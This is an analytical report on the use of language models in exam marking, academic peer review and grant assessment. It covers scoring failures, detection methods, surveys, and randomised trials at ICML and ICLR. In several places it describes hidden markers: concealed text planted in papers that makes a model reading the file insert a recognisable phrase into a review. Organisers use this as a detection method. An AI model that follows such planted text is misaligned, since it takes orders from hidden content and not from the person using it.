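### Where machines already score tests

Automated essay scoring is well established in the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants, and in TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. Williamson also points to the Duolingo English Test, where experts supervise automated scoring by checking its statistics rather than reading each answer. English language tests can repeatedly measure the same skill in the same kind of candidate, so it is worth spending a lot of money to show that automated scoring works. A GCSE history paper is used once, by one year group, and evidence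 that automated scoring works for one paper may not carry over to the next.

Some school systems also use machines to score written answers. Texas introduced an automated scoring engine for its state tests in the 2023–24 school year. The engine was trained on answers that people had scored, and the state planned for people to re-score about a quarter of the responses. School districts soon questioned a sharp rise in zero scores, though the state did not accept that the engine had caused it.

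Massachusetts had a clearer failure in 2025, when a technical fault in automated scoring gave the wrong scores to about 1,400 essays in its state tests. People were supposed to give about one in ten machine-scored essays a second reading, but a teacher noticed the problem when comparing pupils' essays with their scores. If the second readings had been spread evenly, they would have included about 140 of the wrongly scored essays. The sample was therefore probably large enough to reveal the fault, and the weakness probably lay in how the checks were done or what happened to their results.

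Australia considered machine marking for the writing section of its national school tests, NAPLAN, but education ministers had dropped the plan by early 2018 after strong opposition from teachers' unions. Because the plan never went into operation, it shows only that a government can reject automated marking for political reasons before the system has made any errors.

### The case for wider use, and Ofqual's answer

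Supporters of AI marking say it is unfair to compare machines with an ideal examiner. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* lists fatigue, inconsistency and gradual drift in standards among the known problems with human marking. The association, a membership body for people who work with assessment technology, adds that exams have never relied on one person's judgement. Boards use moderation and statistical checks because they expect examiners to make mistakes. The association argues that AI should be judged by whether it can improve this system, and that waiting for it to be perfect makes no sense.

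This is a fair point, and Williamson accepts much of it, noting that AI could remove some of the random error in human marking and deliver results faster. The association's evidence is weaker. It describes a project in which a machine marked tens of thousands of responses and agreed with moderated benchmark marks more than 91% of the time, while uncertain cases went to people. It doesn't name the project or say how many marks each question carried. Agreement of 91% would be remarkable on 20-mark essays, but on one-mark questions it would mean about five wrong marks in a 60-question paper. It also matters whether the remaining 9% were spread across all students or concentrated in one group, which an agreement rate cannot show.

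Sending uncertain cases to people is sensible, but it depends on the system correctly identifying which of its marks are likely to be wrong. Williamson cites research showing that language models' reported confidence is not a reliable guide to their accuracy. A board would need to test separately how well the system identifies uncertain cases.

Ofqual's chief regulator, Ian Bauckham, replied to the general case for AI marking on the day the working paper came out. Bauckham (2026), in *Ofqual boss*, argues that even a "technically perfect" system would fail if people did not understand how it worked or who was responsible for its mistakes. Students accept standardised exams on the promise that employers and universities will value the results, and this depends on public confidence. Bauckham also told MPs that students taking important exams should be able to ask why they got a particular mark,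 according to Heart's *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat*.

The demand for understanding holds machines to a stricter standard than people. Most students have no idea how an examiner arrived at their mark, and Williamson concedes that research cannot fully explain it either. But a person read their work and could be asked to justify the mark, and an exam board is responsible for both the examiner and the mark. So the part of Bauckham's argument about responsibility seems sounder than the part about opacity. If an exam board took full responsibility for a model's marks and had an examiner explain any mark that a student challenged, much of the objection would go away. The public might still not accept this. In 2020, when the pandemic had closed exam halls, Ofqual used a statistical formula to adjust the grades that teachers had proposed, and the government had to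 abandon the results within days.

Williamson also worries about the loss of human examiners. Many are practising teachers, who bring what they learn from marking back to their classrooms. If exam boards stopped hiring them, schools would lose that knowledge, and the boards would have fewer people able to notice when a machine was going wrong. Better models would probably strengthen this argument, because boards would see even less reason to keep paying examiners.

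AI meets much less resistance in everyday schoolwork. Ofqual's rule doesn't cover homework or class tests, and government guidance in June 2025 allowed teachers in England to use AI for low-stakes marking. The main benefit is speed, since feedback on an essay is more useful to a student who still remembers writing it. Bauckham acknowledges that AI could free up teachers' time, but points out that teachers also learn what their students understand by reading their work. A teacher would lose little of this knowledge by handing over a set of spelling tests, but more by handing over every essay for a term.

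### Universities

Ofqual does not regulate degrees, so British universities decide for themselves how staff may use models in marking. Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026), a comment piece by Jim Dickinson, describes the working groups trying to write these rules. The groups have to reconcile university-wide policies with academics who expect to run their own courses. The usual proposal is that a model marks the work first, then an academic checks the result and signs it off.

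In a GCSE, this arrangement would conflict with Williamson's wording about a "primary marker". A degree classification could have weaker protection, which is strange because it may matter more to a student's career than any single GCSE. Dickinson mainly warns that universities could weaken their own defence against appeals, because the limits on challenging an academic's judgement may not cover a mark that no academic really decided.

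Students tend to be "vehemently opposed" when surveys ask whether academics should use AI in marking. Dickinson gives these results little weight because the questions leave out what sort of marking is involved and whether a person will check it. A student might reasonably object to a model grading their dissertation but welcome one that returned comments on a draft the same afternoon. University leaders worry that staff who mark with AI send a confusing message to students they have told to limit their own use of it.

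Dickinson also questions whether a first pass saves much time. If academics think through each piece of work again, they save little time, and if they don't, the judgement is no longer theirs. This argument is persuasive for marks but less so for feedback, because writing the comments can take as long as deciding what to say. A university could require academics to read the work, set the mark and note their reasons, but allow them to use a model to turn the notes into readable feedback. They would still need to check that the model hadn't added criticisms that weren't in the notes.

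## How common model-assisted reviewing and marking is

Reviewers who break a rule on language models usually don't disclose it, and many venues don't ask compliant reviewers whether they used one. Estimates of use are therefore indirect. Some researchers compare word frequencies across all of a conference's reviews. Others run each review through a detector, software that estimates from the wording whether a model wrote a text. Publishers mostly survey reviewers. A few organisers use hidden markers, which are pieces of concealed text in a paper that make a model include a recognisable phrase in the review. The results range from 1.5% to more than half, and much of that spread arises because the estimates count different things.

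### Estimating use from word frequencies

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, certain adjectives suddenly became more common in peer reviews. A sentence in a review for ICLR 2024 was 9.8 times as likely as before to contain "commendable" and 34.7 times as likely to contain "meticulous". Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, used shifts like these to estimate how much review text a model had written or heavily rewritten, without classifying individual reviews.

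The method needs two reference frequencies for each word. The human frequency comes from reviews written before ChatGPT existed. The model frequency comes from reviews that the researchers generated themselves, by giving a model old papers along with the conference's review questions. If a fraction *a* of the sentences in a new batch of reviews came from a model and the rest from people, then for any word:

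observed frequency = (1 − *a*) × human frequency + *a* × model frequency

Suppose a word appears in 1% of human sentences, 10% of model sentences and 2.8% of the sentences in the new batch. If *a* is the fraction of the batch that a model wrote, then 2.8 = (1 − *a*) × 1 + *a* × 10 = 1 + 9*a*, so *a* is 0.2, or about a fifth of the sentences.

A single word is weak evidence, because it might have become fashionable for an unrelated reason, and another word would give a slightly different estimate. Liang and colleagues therefore used all the non-technical adjectives in the reviews and combined them by maximum likelihood, which means they chose the value of *a* that makes the observed reviews most probable.

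For each sentence *x*, they calculated P(*x*), the probability that a person would produce that particular pattern of adjectives. To get it, they multiplied together the human frequency of every adjective in the sentence and, for every adjective not in the sentence, one minus its human frequency. They calculated Q(*x*) the same way from the model frequencies. The probability of the sentence turning up in the mixed batch is then (1 − *a*)P(*x*) + *a*Q(*x*), and the best estimate of *a* is the one that maximises the sum of the logarithms over all sentences:

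L(*a*) = Σ log[(1 − *a*)P(*x*) + *a*Q(*x*)]

With only one word, the longer formula gives the same answer as the simple equation. If 28 of 1,000 sentences contain the word, then L(*a*) = 28 log(0.01 + 0.09*a*) + 972 log(0.99 − 0.09*a*), which peaks where 0.01 + 0.09*a* equals 0.028, so *a* is again 0.2. The longer formula is useful because it can also add up evidence from several words in a sentence. If a sentence contains two adjectives that a model uses ten times as often as people do, it is about a hundred times as likely to be the model's.

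That multiplication assumes that adjectives occur independently, which they don't. The researchers checked how much this mattered by mixing human reviews from before ChatGPT with model-generated ones in known proportions. Their estimates were within 2.4 percentage points of the true proportions.

Liang and colleagues then applied the method to reviews written for four conferences after ChatGPT's release. They estimated that a model had written or substantially modified 6.5% of sentences at CoRL 2023, a robotics conference, 9.1% at NeurIPS 2023, 10.6% at ICLR 2024 and 16.9% at EMNLP 2023, a conference on language processing. The CoRL estimate is probably too high, because the method also gave 2.4% for CoRL reviews from before ChatGPT, when the true figure was presumably about zero. In reviews for 15 Nature Portfolio journals, they found no significant change after ChatGPT's release.

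These percentages are shares of sentences, not reviewers. A figure of 10% could mean that one reviewer in ten had a model write the whole review, or that every reviewer had it write a tenth of theirs. The figures also leave out light use. When the researchers had ChatGPT correct the typos and grammar of human reviews, the estimate barely changed, but when they had it expand an outline into a full review, the method counted nearly all of the result as the model's. They say that reviewers who used a model to expand their own notes could explain much of what they found.

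The estimated share was higher in reviews submitted within three days of the deadline, among reviewers who had little confidence in their reviews, and among those who replied less to authors. This pattern is consistent with tired, hurried reviewers using models. It doesn't show that models made reviewers less engaged, because those who used ChatGPT may have been less engaged already.

The 2023 figures are now dated, and repeating the exercise today would be harder. One problem is that the model frequency has to come from the models reviewers actually use. If the true share in the worked example were still 20%, but reviewers had switched to a newer model that uses the word in only 5% of sentences, the word would appear in 1.8% of the new sentences. Anyone still using the old 10% would then estimate *a* at about 9%, less than half the true share. Another problem is that people can pick up the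 habits of the text they read. If the model frequency were still 10% but the human frequency had risen unnoticed from 1% to 1.5%, the estimate would be about 24%. Researchers can fix the first problem by generating fresh model text, but the second is difficult because nobody can now collect a large set of new reviews that are certain to be human.

### Scanning reviews one at a time

Unlike the word-frequency method, a detector classifies each review individually. The best-known scan began in November 2025, when Graham Neubig, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, suspected that a model had written some of his reviews and offered a bounty for an analysis of all the submissions and reviews at ICLR 2026. Pangram, which sells a detector, took up the offer. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, reported that the detector classed 15,899 reviews as fully generated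 and found some sign of a model in more than half. Emi gives a round total of 70,000 reviews, but Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) gives 75,800, which matches the 21% in Emi's title.

Pangram has an interest in the result, and Emi ends by urging conferences to adopt AI detection. But the company did run a sensible check by testing the same software on the reviews from ICLR 2022, which predate ChatGPT. The software wrongly classed about one in 1,000 as lightly edited by a model, one in 5,000 as moderately edited, one in 10,000 as heavily edited, and none as fully generated. If people had written all 75,800 of the 2026 reviews unaided, similar error rates would have produced about 100 flags in total. Such errors therefore can't explain thousands of flagged reviews unless human writing has changed a great deal since 2022.

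The check is much less informative about polishing, because no reviewer in 2022 had a model rewrite a finished review. Saha and colleagues found that detectors often class such reviews as the model's work. Some of the 15,899 reviews may be by people who read the paper, decided what was wrong with it, and had a model put that into better English. The 21% is therefore a good estimate of how many reviews have a model's wording throughout, but a poorer estimate of how often reviewers delegated their judgement.

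Emi argues that reviewers did delegate their judgment to models, because the reviews with more AI in them gave higher scores, and scores should not change if a model only rewords a person's opinion. This doesn't follow, because reviewers who use models may be more lenient, or less sure of themselves and so less willing to reject. The pattern itself is also in some doubt. The commentary *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* reports that earlier analyses found generated reviews to be harsher, and that Pangram's detector had missed some reviews clearly written by a model.

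In *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, Shen and Wang (2026) trained their own detector on ICLR reviews from 2021 and imitations written by a DeepSeek model, then ran it on samples of nearly 2,000 reviews a year. It flagged 2 reviews from ICLR 2022, none from 2023, 7.3% of those from 2024 and 20.0% of those from 2025.

The 20% and Pangram's 21% cover consecutive conferences, so they don't measure the same thing. If both were exactly right, the share of generated reviews would have barely grown in a year when AI use was otherwise rising. The two detectors probably differ in how much AI editing they allow before classing a review as generated. Shen and Wang's detector had only two classes, so a heavily edited review had to go into one or the other. They also trained it on the output of one model given one prompt, and acknowledge that they don't know how well it handles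 text from ChatGPT or Gemini. Their result still supports the rough size of Pangram's figure and shows that the problem isn't an artifact of Pangram's detector.

### Journals outside computing

Machine learning researchers build these models, so they are unlikely to be typical. Use is lower in the other fields where it has been measured, but it is growing fast there too.

*Nature Communications*, which publishes across the sciences, was among the journals where Liang and colleagues had found no sign of model-assisted reviewing. Shen and Wang trained a second detector on the journal's own older reviews, and it flagged 8 of 460 reviews from 2024 (1.7%) and 50 of 406 from 2025 (12.3%). The 2025 figure could easily be off by three points in either direction because of sampling error, but chance can't account for a sevenfold rise.

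In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale ran a detector over the reviewer comments at ten journals of the American Association for Cancer Research. It flagged 348 of 7,211 sets of comments (4.8%) from 2024, but only 4 of 12,908 from before ChatGPT's release.

The cancer journals prohibited reviewers from using generative AI in late 2023. Detections fell from 46 to 34 in the last quarter of that year, then began rising again. (The researchers describe the drop as more than 50%, but these figures give 26%.) A drop of 12 reviews in one quarter is weak evidence that the ban had any effect, and the later rise suggests fairly strongly that any large effect didn't last.

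The most recent figures come from the editors of *Organization Science*, a management journal, who studied the reviews it received. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) scored 10,389 reviews from January 2021 to February 2026 with Pangram's detector, which rates each text from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully generated). By early 2026, more than 30% of reviews scored above 0.15, the level at which the editors start to count AI use. The fastest-growing group scored between 0.3 and 0.7, a range that their experiments suggest indicates substantial use of a model in the writing. They left out the 21% of reviews that arrived as PDF files.

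Gartenberg and colleagues thank Pangram for research credits and technical support, so their study is not a fully independent test of its detector. They cite a 2025 outside evaluation by the economists Jabarian and Imas, who found that the detector wrongly flagged fewer than one in 1,000 human texts and missed between 0.45% and 3.8% of generated ones. These error rates are excellent for text straight from a model.

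Detectors are less informative about text that a person has reworked. The editors used AI to outline sections of their article, find better phrasing and compare it with earlier research, then revised it extensively by hand. The detector gave the article 8.8% and classed it as "100% Human". A reviewer who asked a model for a list of weaknesses and wrote them up in their own words would presumably get a similar score, although ICML's permissive policy forbids this. Detectors therefore miss the kind of delegation that matters most if the reviewer rewords the model's output.

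### Asking reviewers

Surveys can detect AI use that leaves no trace in the wording, and they produce the highest estimates. The publisher Frontiers surveyed 1,645 researchers worldwide in May and June 2025 and reported in *Most peer reviewers now use AI, and publishing policy must keep pace* (2025) that 53% of reviewers use AI tools.

The share behind that average differs widely by region. NISO's *New Report Highlights Growth in Use of AI by Peer Reviewers* (2026) puts it at 77% in China, 65% in Africa, 46% in Europe and 31% in North America. The average therefore depends heavily on who replied. A survey split evenly between Chinese and North American reviewers would report 54%, even if reviewers in each region behaved the same as now. Frontiers' figure of 87% for early-career researchers seems to cover AI use in research generally, rather than peer review specifically, for which NISO gives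 61%.

Physical scientists reported less use. IOP Publishing (2025), which publishes physics journals, found that 32% of its respondents had used generative AI when reviewing. Most often, they wrote a review themselves and had a model improve its grammar and flow. The next most common use was having a model summarise the manuscript, which usually means uploading some or all of it, and most publishers forbid that. A 2024 survey of researchers in all fields by the publisher Wiley had found only 12%. Rapid adoption over the year probably explains some of the gap, but the two surveys also asked different people different questions.

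Among the same physicists, 57% of the 345 who answered said they would be unhappy if reviewers used AI to write reports on their own papers, and 42% would be unhappy even if reviewers only used it to "augment" the reports. People who dislike a practice have some reason to understate how often they do it themselves.

*Conducting Eating Disorder Research in the Era of Generative AI* reports a small survey of eating-disorder researchers in which 23 of the 110 respondents who used generative AI in research (20.9%) had also used it in peer review. The share of all respondents is about 15%, based on the 158 people who answered a later question put to the whole sample and assuming nobody outside the 110 used AI for reviewing. Sixteen of the 23 had used it for reviewing occasionally or less. Thirteen had used it to polish a review, eight to turn bullet points into paragraphs, and two to draft a full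 review from uploaded material, which they then edited.

The evidence for both physical scientists and eating-disorder researchers is self-reported, and there is no scan of the same people's reviews to compare it with. Asking recipients doesn't help much either, because they are guessing. In the eating-disorder survey, 15% thought they had received AI-generated feedback and 18% were unsure.

### Why the figures disagree

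Different ways of measuring model use can give different figures for the same reviewers, all of them correct. Suppose 100 reviewers write four reviews each, and 50 of them use a model. Thirty only ask it to explain things. The other 20 have it rewrite half the sentences in two of their four reviews. Two of those 20 also upload papers containing hidden markers and paste the model's answers, including the planted phrases, into both reviews. A survey answered honestly would find that 50% of reviewers used a model. A perfect detector would flag 40 of the 400 reviews, or 10%. The word-frequency method would estimate that a model had rewritten 5% of sentences, and the hidden markers would identify 1% of reviews.

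ICML 2026 is the only venue where researchers have used three of these methods on the same round of reviewing, and Kim and colleagues report all three results. The last column of the table gives the results for the conservative policy, which banned any deliberate use of language models.

| Method | What it counts | What it misses | ICML 2026, conservative policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | Sentences that a model wrote or heavily rewrote | Light polishing, and who used the model | No estimate |
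| Detector | Reviews whose wording resembles a model's | Ideas from a model in the reviewer's own words | 47.8% of sampled reviews generated or mixed |
| Survey | Reviewers who say they used a model | Users who don't reply or don't admit it | 22.5% of respondents |
| Hidden marker | Reviews that contain the planted phrase | Anyone who didn't upload the file or removed the phrase | About 1.5% of reviews |

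The hidden markers set a lower bound on model use. A flag is very strong evidence that a reviewer used a model, but the markers miss reviewers who copy out a few paragraphs instead of uploading the file, or who read the model's answer without pasting it. Under the permissive policy, where reviewers had much less to hide, 91.5% of respondents said they had used a model, but the markers flagged only 2.9% of reviews.

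The gap between the detector and the survey is harder to explain. In the invented example the survey gave the higher figure, because many people used a model without letting it write anything. At ICML, under the ban, the survey gave less than half the detector's figure. Some reviewers probably did not want to admit breaking a rule, even anonymously, and the organisers excluded those they had already caught. But the detector may also have flagged reviews that broke no rule. ICML excused inadvertent use through grammar checkers that contain a model, and a reviewer who accepted all of a checker's suggestions could easily end up with a "mixed" review without realising they had used one. The true rate of rule-breaking probably lies somewhere between 22.5% and 47.8%, and any rate in that range is a problem for a conference that had promised some authors reviews without models.

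Timing explains much of the remaining disagreement. The estimates by Liang and colleagues describe reviewers about a year after ChatGPT became available, the cancer journals' figure is for 2024, and the ICLR scan and the large surveys date from 2025. As a measure of current use, the 6.5–16.9% range is about three years out of date, and even the estimates from early 2026 are probably low by now.

### Grant review

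The evidence on grant assessors' use of AI is self-reported or anecdotal. Candid, an American organisation that collects data on charities, asked foundations whether they used generative AI to screen applicants or help decide whom to fund. *Will AI soon be reviewing your grant applications?* (Mika, 2025) reports that, of 529 foundations, 1% said yes, 97% said no and 2% didn't know. About a third had not ruled it out for the next few years. One foundation that already used AI said it used it to summarise applications and report on trends.

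That 1% counts foundations that have adopted a model as an organisation. It excludes outside experts who paste proposals into a chatbot on their own, which the person filling in the survey would not know about. Applicants have occasionally spotted what looks like such use. In 2023, applicants to the Australian Research Council alleged that assessors had used ChatGPT, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant assessors accused of using ChatGPT to write feedback* (2023). One assessor had apparently left in the words "regenerate response", the label of a button in ChatGPT at the time. Cases like that show that it happens, but not how often.

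*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) describes how the Spanish foundation La Caixa openly uses language models to score grant proposals. Two experts take a quick look at the proposals with the lowest scores, and if both agree that one is weak, the foundation rejects it without the usual three detailed reviews. This has saved a small number of reviews, and La Caixa seems to be the first funder to screen proposals this way.

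Researchers know much more about applicants' use of language models than about assessors' use. *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects* (2026) estimates that a model wrote about 20% of the abstracts for projects that Japan's main research grant scheme funded in the 2026 fiscal year. It also cites estimates that models wrote between 8% and 20% of the sentences in US federal grant texts by 2025. These estimates don't cover reviewers. Researchers can scan applicants' abstracts because funders publish them, whereas assessors' reports normally go only to the funder and the applicant. A funder could check its assessors' use of models by scanning its own archive, as the editors of *Organization Science* did.

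### Marking

None of these scans and surveys covers teachers or lecturers, and most of the methods work badly for marking. Neither word frequencies nor a detector can show who chose a mark of 14 out of 20, because the mark has no wording. Written feedback usually goes privately to one student, and much of it is short. A comment like "good use of evidence, but define your terms" contains very little text for a detector to analyse. Even where a detector could identify generated feedback, it couldn't distinguish a lecturer who let the model set the mark from one who set it and had the model write up the reasons.

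The remaining option is to ask the markers, and the results will depend heavily on the question. A teacher who plans lessons with a chatbot but marks every essay by hand would answer yes to "Do you use AI in your work?" A more useful survey would ask separately whether a model had drafted feedback, suggested a mark or set one, and whether the work was a class exercise or counted towards a qualification. In England, a tutor who reported letting a model alone set marks for a regulated qualification would be admitting to a breach of Ofqual's rule. The ICML survey suggests that a fair number of people will admit to something like that anonymously, and that quite a few others may not.

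Official use is easier to establish than individual teachers' use of chatbots to mark essays, which they don't announce. A school system that buys a scoring engine generally has to say so. Texas, for example, announced its engine along with the share of answers that people would re-score.

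## What live trials in peer review found

Three AI conferences have each changed something during a real round of reviewing and measured what happened, which is a more direct way to learn whether models affect how papers fare than counting the reviewers who use them. ICML varied the rule on reviewers' private use of models, ICLR sent reviewers automated advice on their reviews, and AAAI added an openly labelled model review to every paper. ICML and ICLR ran randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets which treatment, so the groups should otherwise be alike. Simply comparing reviews written with and without a model lacks this safeguard, since different kinds of reviewer may choose to use one. AAAI had no comparison group.

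### The ICML 2026 experiment

Kim and colleagues worked with ICML's organisers to randomly assign papers, and then reviewers, to either a conservative policy, which banned language models, or a permissive one.

Authors had said they would accept the permissive policy for 16,877 papers. The organisers switched a random tenth of these papers (1,686) to the conservative policy and left the other 15,191 unchanged, so all authors who had insisted on a ban kept it.

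For the second randomisation, the organisers took reviewers who would accept either policy and whose papers all allowed the permissive one. They randomly assigned 1,008 of them to the conservative policy and 912 to the permissive one. By chance, 940 papers had at least one reviewer from each group, so the researchers could compare reviews of the same paper written under different policies.

| Outcome | Papers switched to the conservative policy | Papers left under the permissive policy | Same paper: permissive minus conservative (95% confidence interval) |
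|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% | Not applicable |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 | 0.002 (−0.067 to 0.071) |
| Reviewer's confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 | 0.004 (−0.064 to 0.072) |
| Length in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 | 199 (44 to 354) |
| Quality as rated by area chairs (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | 0.03 | −0.007 (−0.112 to 0.097) |

The policy made almost no difference to scores, confidence or acceptance. Reviewers allowed to use a model wrote slightly more, which was the only effect that appeared in both comparisons. In the comparison of papers, the difference was 250 characters, or about 40 words.

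Area chairs graded the quality of reviews from 0 to 6, and the researchers rescaled each chair's grades so that harsh and generous chairs were comparable. Reviews of permissive-policy papers scored 0.08 higher, a small difference on a five-point range. Adjusting for length cut the gap to 0.04, so length seems to explain about half of it. Kim and colleagues point to an earlier experiment at NeurIPS, in which people gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had padded without adding anything useful.

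The other half may have little to do with models. Switching a paper to the conservative policy changed both its rule and its reviewers, because people who had asked for the permissive policy could only review permissive-policy papers. If those people write better reviews, the permissive group would look better even if the rule had no effect. The comparison within papers avoids this problem and found no quality difference, but only 560 of the 940 papers had ratings for both sides.

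The lowest grade on the rating scale, zero, covers reviews that look fully generated by a model as well as generic and dismissive ones. A chair who suspected that a model had written a useful review might therefore give it a zero, which would count against the permissive policy.

### How far reviewers followed the rules

Kim and colleagues ran a sample of reviews through Pangram's detector, which classified 52.2% of reviews of conservative-policy papers as human-written, against 37.0% for permissive-policy papers. Among the randomly assigned reviewers, the figures were 48.2% and 35.4%, so the conservative policy's ban changed how people wrote in only about one review in eight.

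Even among reviewers who had asked for the ban, the detector classed only 59.0% of reviews as human-written. About four in ten showed signs of a model, although some of those may be false alarms. Authors who had insisted on the ban did not get a larger share of human-written reviews than authors whose papers the organisers switched at random. The shares were 50.6% and 58.8%, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

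The researchers ran their anonymous survey in July 2026, after the conference announced its decisions. Of the respondents under the ban, 22.5% admitted using a model, and 155 of the 425 under the permissive policy (36.5%) reported at least one forbidden use. The most common forbidden use was brainstorming feedback or questions (24.2%), followed by drafting an outline or part of the review (16.2%) and identifying strengths or weaknesses (14.8%).

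These figures favour the ban more than they first appear to. Under the ban any use was a breach, even fixing commas, so at most 22.5% of those respondents can have admitted to delegating judgement, compared with 36.5% under the looser rule. This gives some support to the worry that allowing people to polish their writing with a model leads to every other use. But many of the people under the permissive policy had asked for it, and might have delegated more under any rule. People under a ban also have more reason not to admit use.

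Top reviewers were also overrepresented in the sample. ICML gave its top quarter of reviewers a "Gold" award, but they made up 41% of the reviewers who answered the question about awards. Reweighting the answers to correct for this barely changed the rates, which became 23.3% and 35.9%. Reweighting can't correct for other ways in which people who ignored the survey may differ from those who answered it.

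When reviewers explained uses they thought might have been inappropriate, they mostly blamed their workload, lack of time and unclear boundaries. Some felt they no longer fully owned their reviews, and one admitted to sometimes being "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment". Clearer rules would help reviewers who didn't know what was allowed, but would do little for those with too many papers and too little time. Many respondents wanted conferences to assign fewer papers.

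Among reviewers who used a model, about 76% said it had saved them time, 76% said it had improved their reviews, and 57% said it had made them more confident. In the trial, permission to use a model had no detectable effect on confidence and very little on rated quality. Both findings could be true, because the survey asked only users and the trial included everyone. But if most users had become noticeably more confident, the confidence scores should have reflected it at least slightly, so some of the benefit is probably imagined. The trial did not measure time, and the reported savings may well be real.

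### What the ICML result means

The ICML trial measured the effect of assigning reviewers a rule. Many reviewers behaved the same way under either rule, so the trial does not prove that model-written reviews do no harm.

Among the randomly assigned reviewers, the share of reviews that the detector classed as generated or mixed was 12.8 percentage points higher under the permissive policy. If the policy affected scores only through those extra reviews, dividing its average effect across all reviews by 0.128 gives a rough estimate of the effect per changed review. The top of the confidence interval, 0.071 points, becomes about 0.55 points, and the bottom becomes about −0.52. The trial could therefore have missed a model's effect of half a point in either direction on a reviewer's score, which is a large effect on a scale where 3 means "weak reject" and 4 means "weak accept".

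Letting reviewers use a model for lighter tasks, such as explaining a passage or tidying their prose, probably doesn't shift scores by much. In the survey, reported use of any kind was 69 percentage points higher under the permissive policy than under the ban. Dividing by 0.69 instead of 0.128 gives a largest plausible effect of about 0.1 points on the score, though this is only a guide because the survey respondents weren't randomly assigned. It is still unclear whether letting a model write the review shifts scores much.

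Similar acceptance rates also don't show that the same papers got in, since a conference could accept 27% of papers under each rule but choose quite different ones. The trial didn't test whether the reviews' criticisms were correct. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a model-written review may look better to an area chair without being more accurate, and may even contain less useful information.

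The trial also left out area chairs' use of models. Of the 160 area chairs who answered the survey, 75 said they had used a model for their duties. Nearly half of those who described their use had asked it to pull together the reviewers' opinions. Models may therefore have influenced some decisions in both groups of papers, whatever rule the reviewers followed.

The available evidence on the effect of model-written reviews themselves is observational. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) compared how well scores from human and AI reviews predicted ICLR 2026's decisions. They used AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. On 8,015 papers with at least one review of each kind, human scores had an AUC of 0.822 and AI scores 0.710.

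Much of the gap between human and AI reviews may come from how many of each a paper had. If a paper has three human reviews and one AI review, the human average will be steadier. On the 1,850 papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the gap shrank to 0.798 for human reviews against 0.751 for AI reviews. Area chairs may also have ignored reviews that looked generated, which would make AI scores poor predictors of decisions even if they were right. All the reviews together predicted decisions best, at 0.884 on the larger set of papers.

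A better test would control reviewers' model use directly, as NeurIPS set out to do in its 2026 experiment with volunteers. Area chairs assess the reviews without knowing which model-use condition each came from, and the logged exchanges should make it possible to link a reviewer's prompts to the resulting review. The experiment will still provide little evidence about reviewers who would never volunteer to have their prompts logged.

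### Automated advice at ICLR 2025

ICLR ran its trial in late 2024, for its 2025 conference. Reviewers submitted their reviews as usual. About an hour later, those selected for the trial received private comments from a model, which they could act on or ignore. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes the system and its results.

The system looked for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 each read the paper and the review and proposed comments. Further calls to the same model merged the two lists, removed errors and nitpicking, and put the rest into a standard format. The software then ran four automatic tests, including one for comments that merely praised the reviewer, and posted nothing if the comments failed twice. Processing each review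 took about a minute and cost around 50 cents.

The researchers randomly split the papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews were eligible for feedback. This gave 22,467 eligible reviews and 22,364 controls. Of the eligible reviews, 18,946 received feedback. The system rated another 2,692 as good enough already, and its comments on the remaining 829 failed the tests.

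Reviewers updated 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, against 9.4% of the controls. The first figure leaves out reviews that were already good, so the two groups aren't quite comparable. But even if reviewers had updated none of the 3,521 selected reviews that got no feedback, the rate across all selected reviews would be 22.4%, so the feedback clearly made reviewers more likely to edit.

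It is harder to say whether the edits were worth making. Reviewers selected for feedback lengthened their reviews by an average of 14 words more than reviewers in the control group. Thakkar and colleagues give more prominence to an 80-word increase, but that is the average among reviewers who chose to update their reviews, and they may have been more diligent to begin with. When a reviewer had been selected, authors' rebuttals were 6% longer and reviewers' replies were 5.5% longer. Thakkar and colleagues treat this as a sign of engagement, but it could also mean that authors had more requests to deal with.

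The direct evidence on quality is a blind comparison in which two AI researchers preferred the revised review to the original in 89% of 100 cases. The cases included only reviews whose reviewers had updated them and adopted more than 60% of the advice. *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, a blog post by team members Zou and Thakkar, reports that the feedback "improved review quality in 89% of the cases" but omits how the cases were chosen. Nearly three-quarters of the reviews that received feedback didn't change, so the figure is weak evidence about the typical review.

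Reviewers took up 12,222 of the 69,836 suggestions, by the team's count. The team made that count with Claude Sonnet 3.5, the same model that wrote the suggestions, although its labels matched human labels on 92% of a 222-item test set.

Some reviewers' use of the system's suggestions looks a lot like delegation. In one example that the study presents as a success, a reviewer had complained that a submission's authors tested their method only on classification. The system suggested two questions the reviewer might ask about other visual tasks, and the reviewer pasted both into the review word for word. ICML's permissive policy, written a year later, forbids asking a model for questions to put to the authors. This is a mild case because the criticism was the reviewer's own, but the submission's authors would have spent time answering questions that no person had thought of.

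The system also seldom told reviewers that they had misread the paper. To guard against false corrections, its designers sensibly required it to be certain and to quote the relevant passage before doing so. As a result, nearly all its advice concerned how specific a comment was rather than whether it was true.

ICLR accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% of papers with none. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and Zou and Thakkar say this is consistent with the tool's aim of improving discussion without favouring or opposing papers. But it would be premature to call the tool neutral, because with groups this large the result is compatible with anything from a very slight fall to a rise of about three points. A true rise of 1.5 points would mean roughly 170 more acceptances if every paper were eligible.

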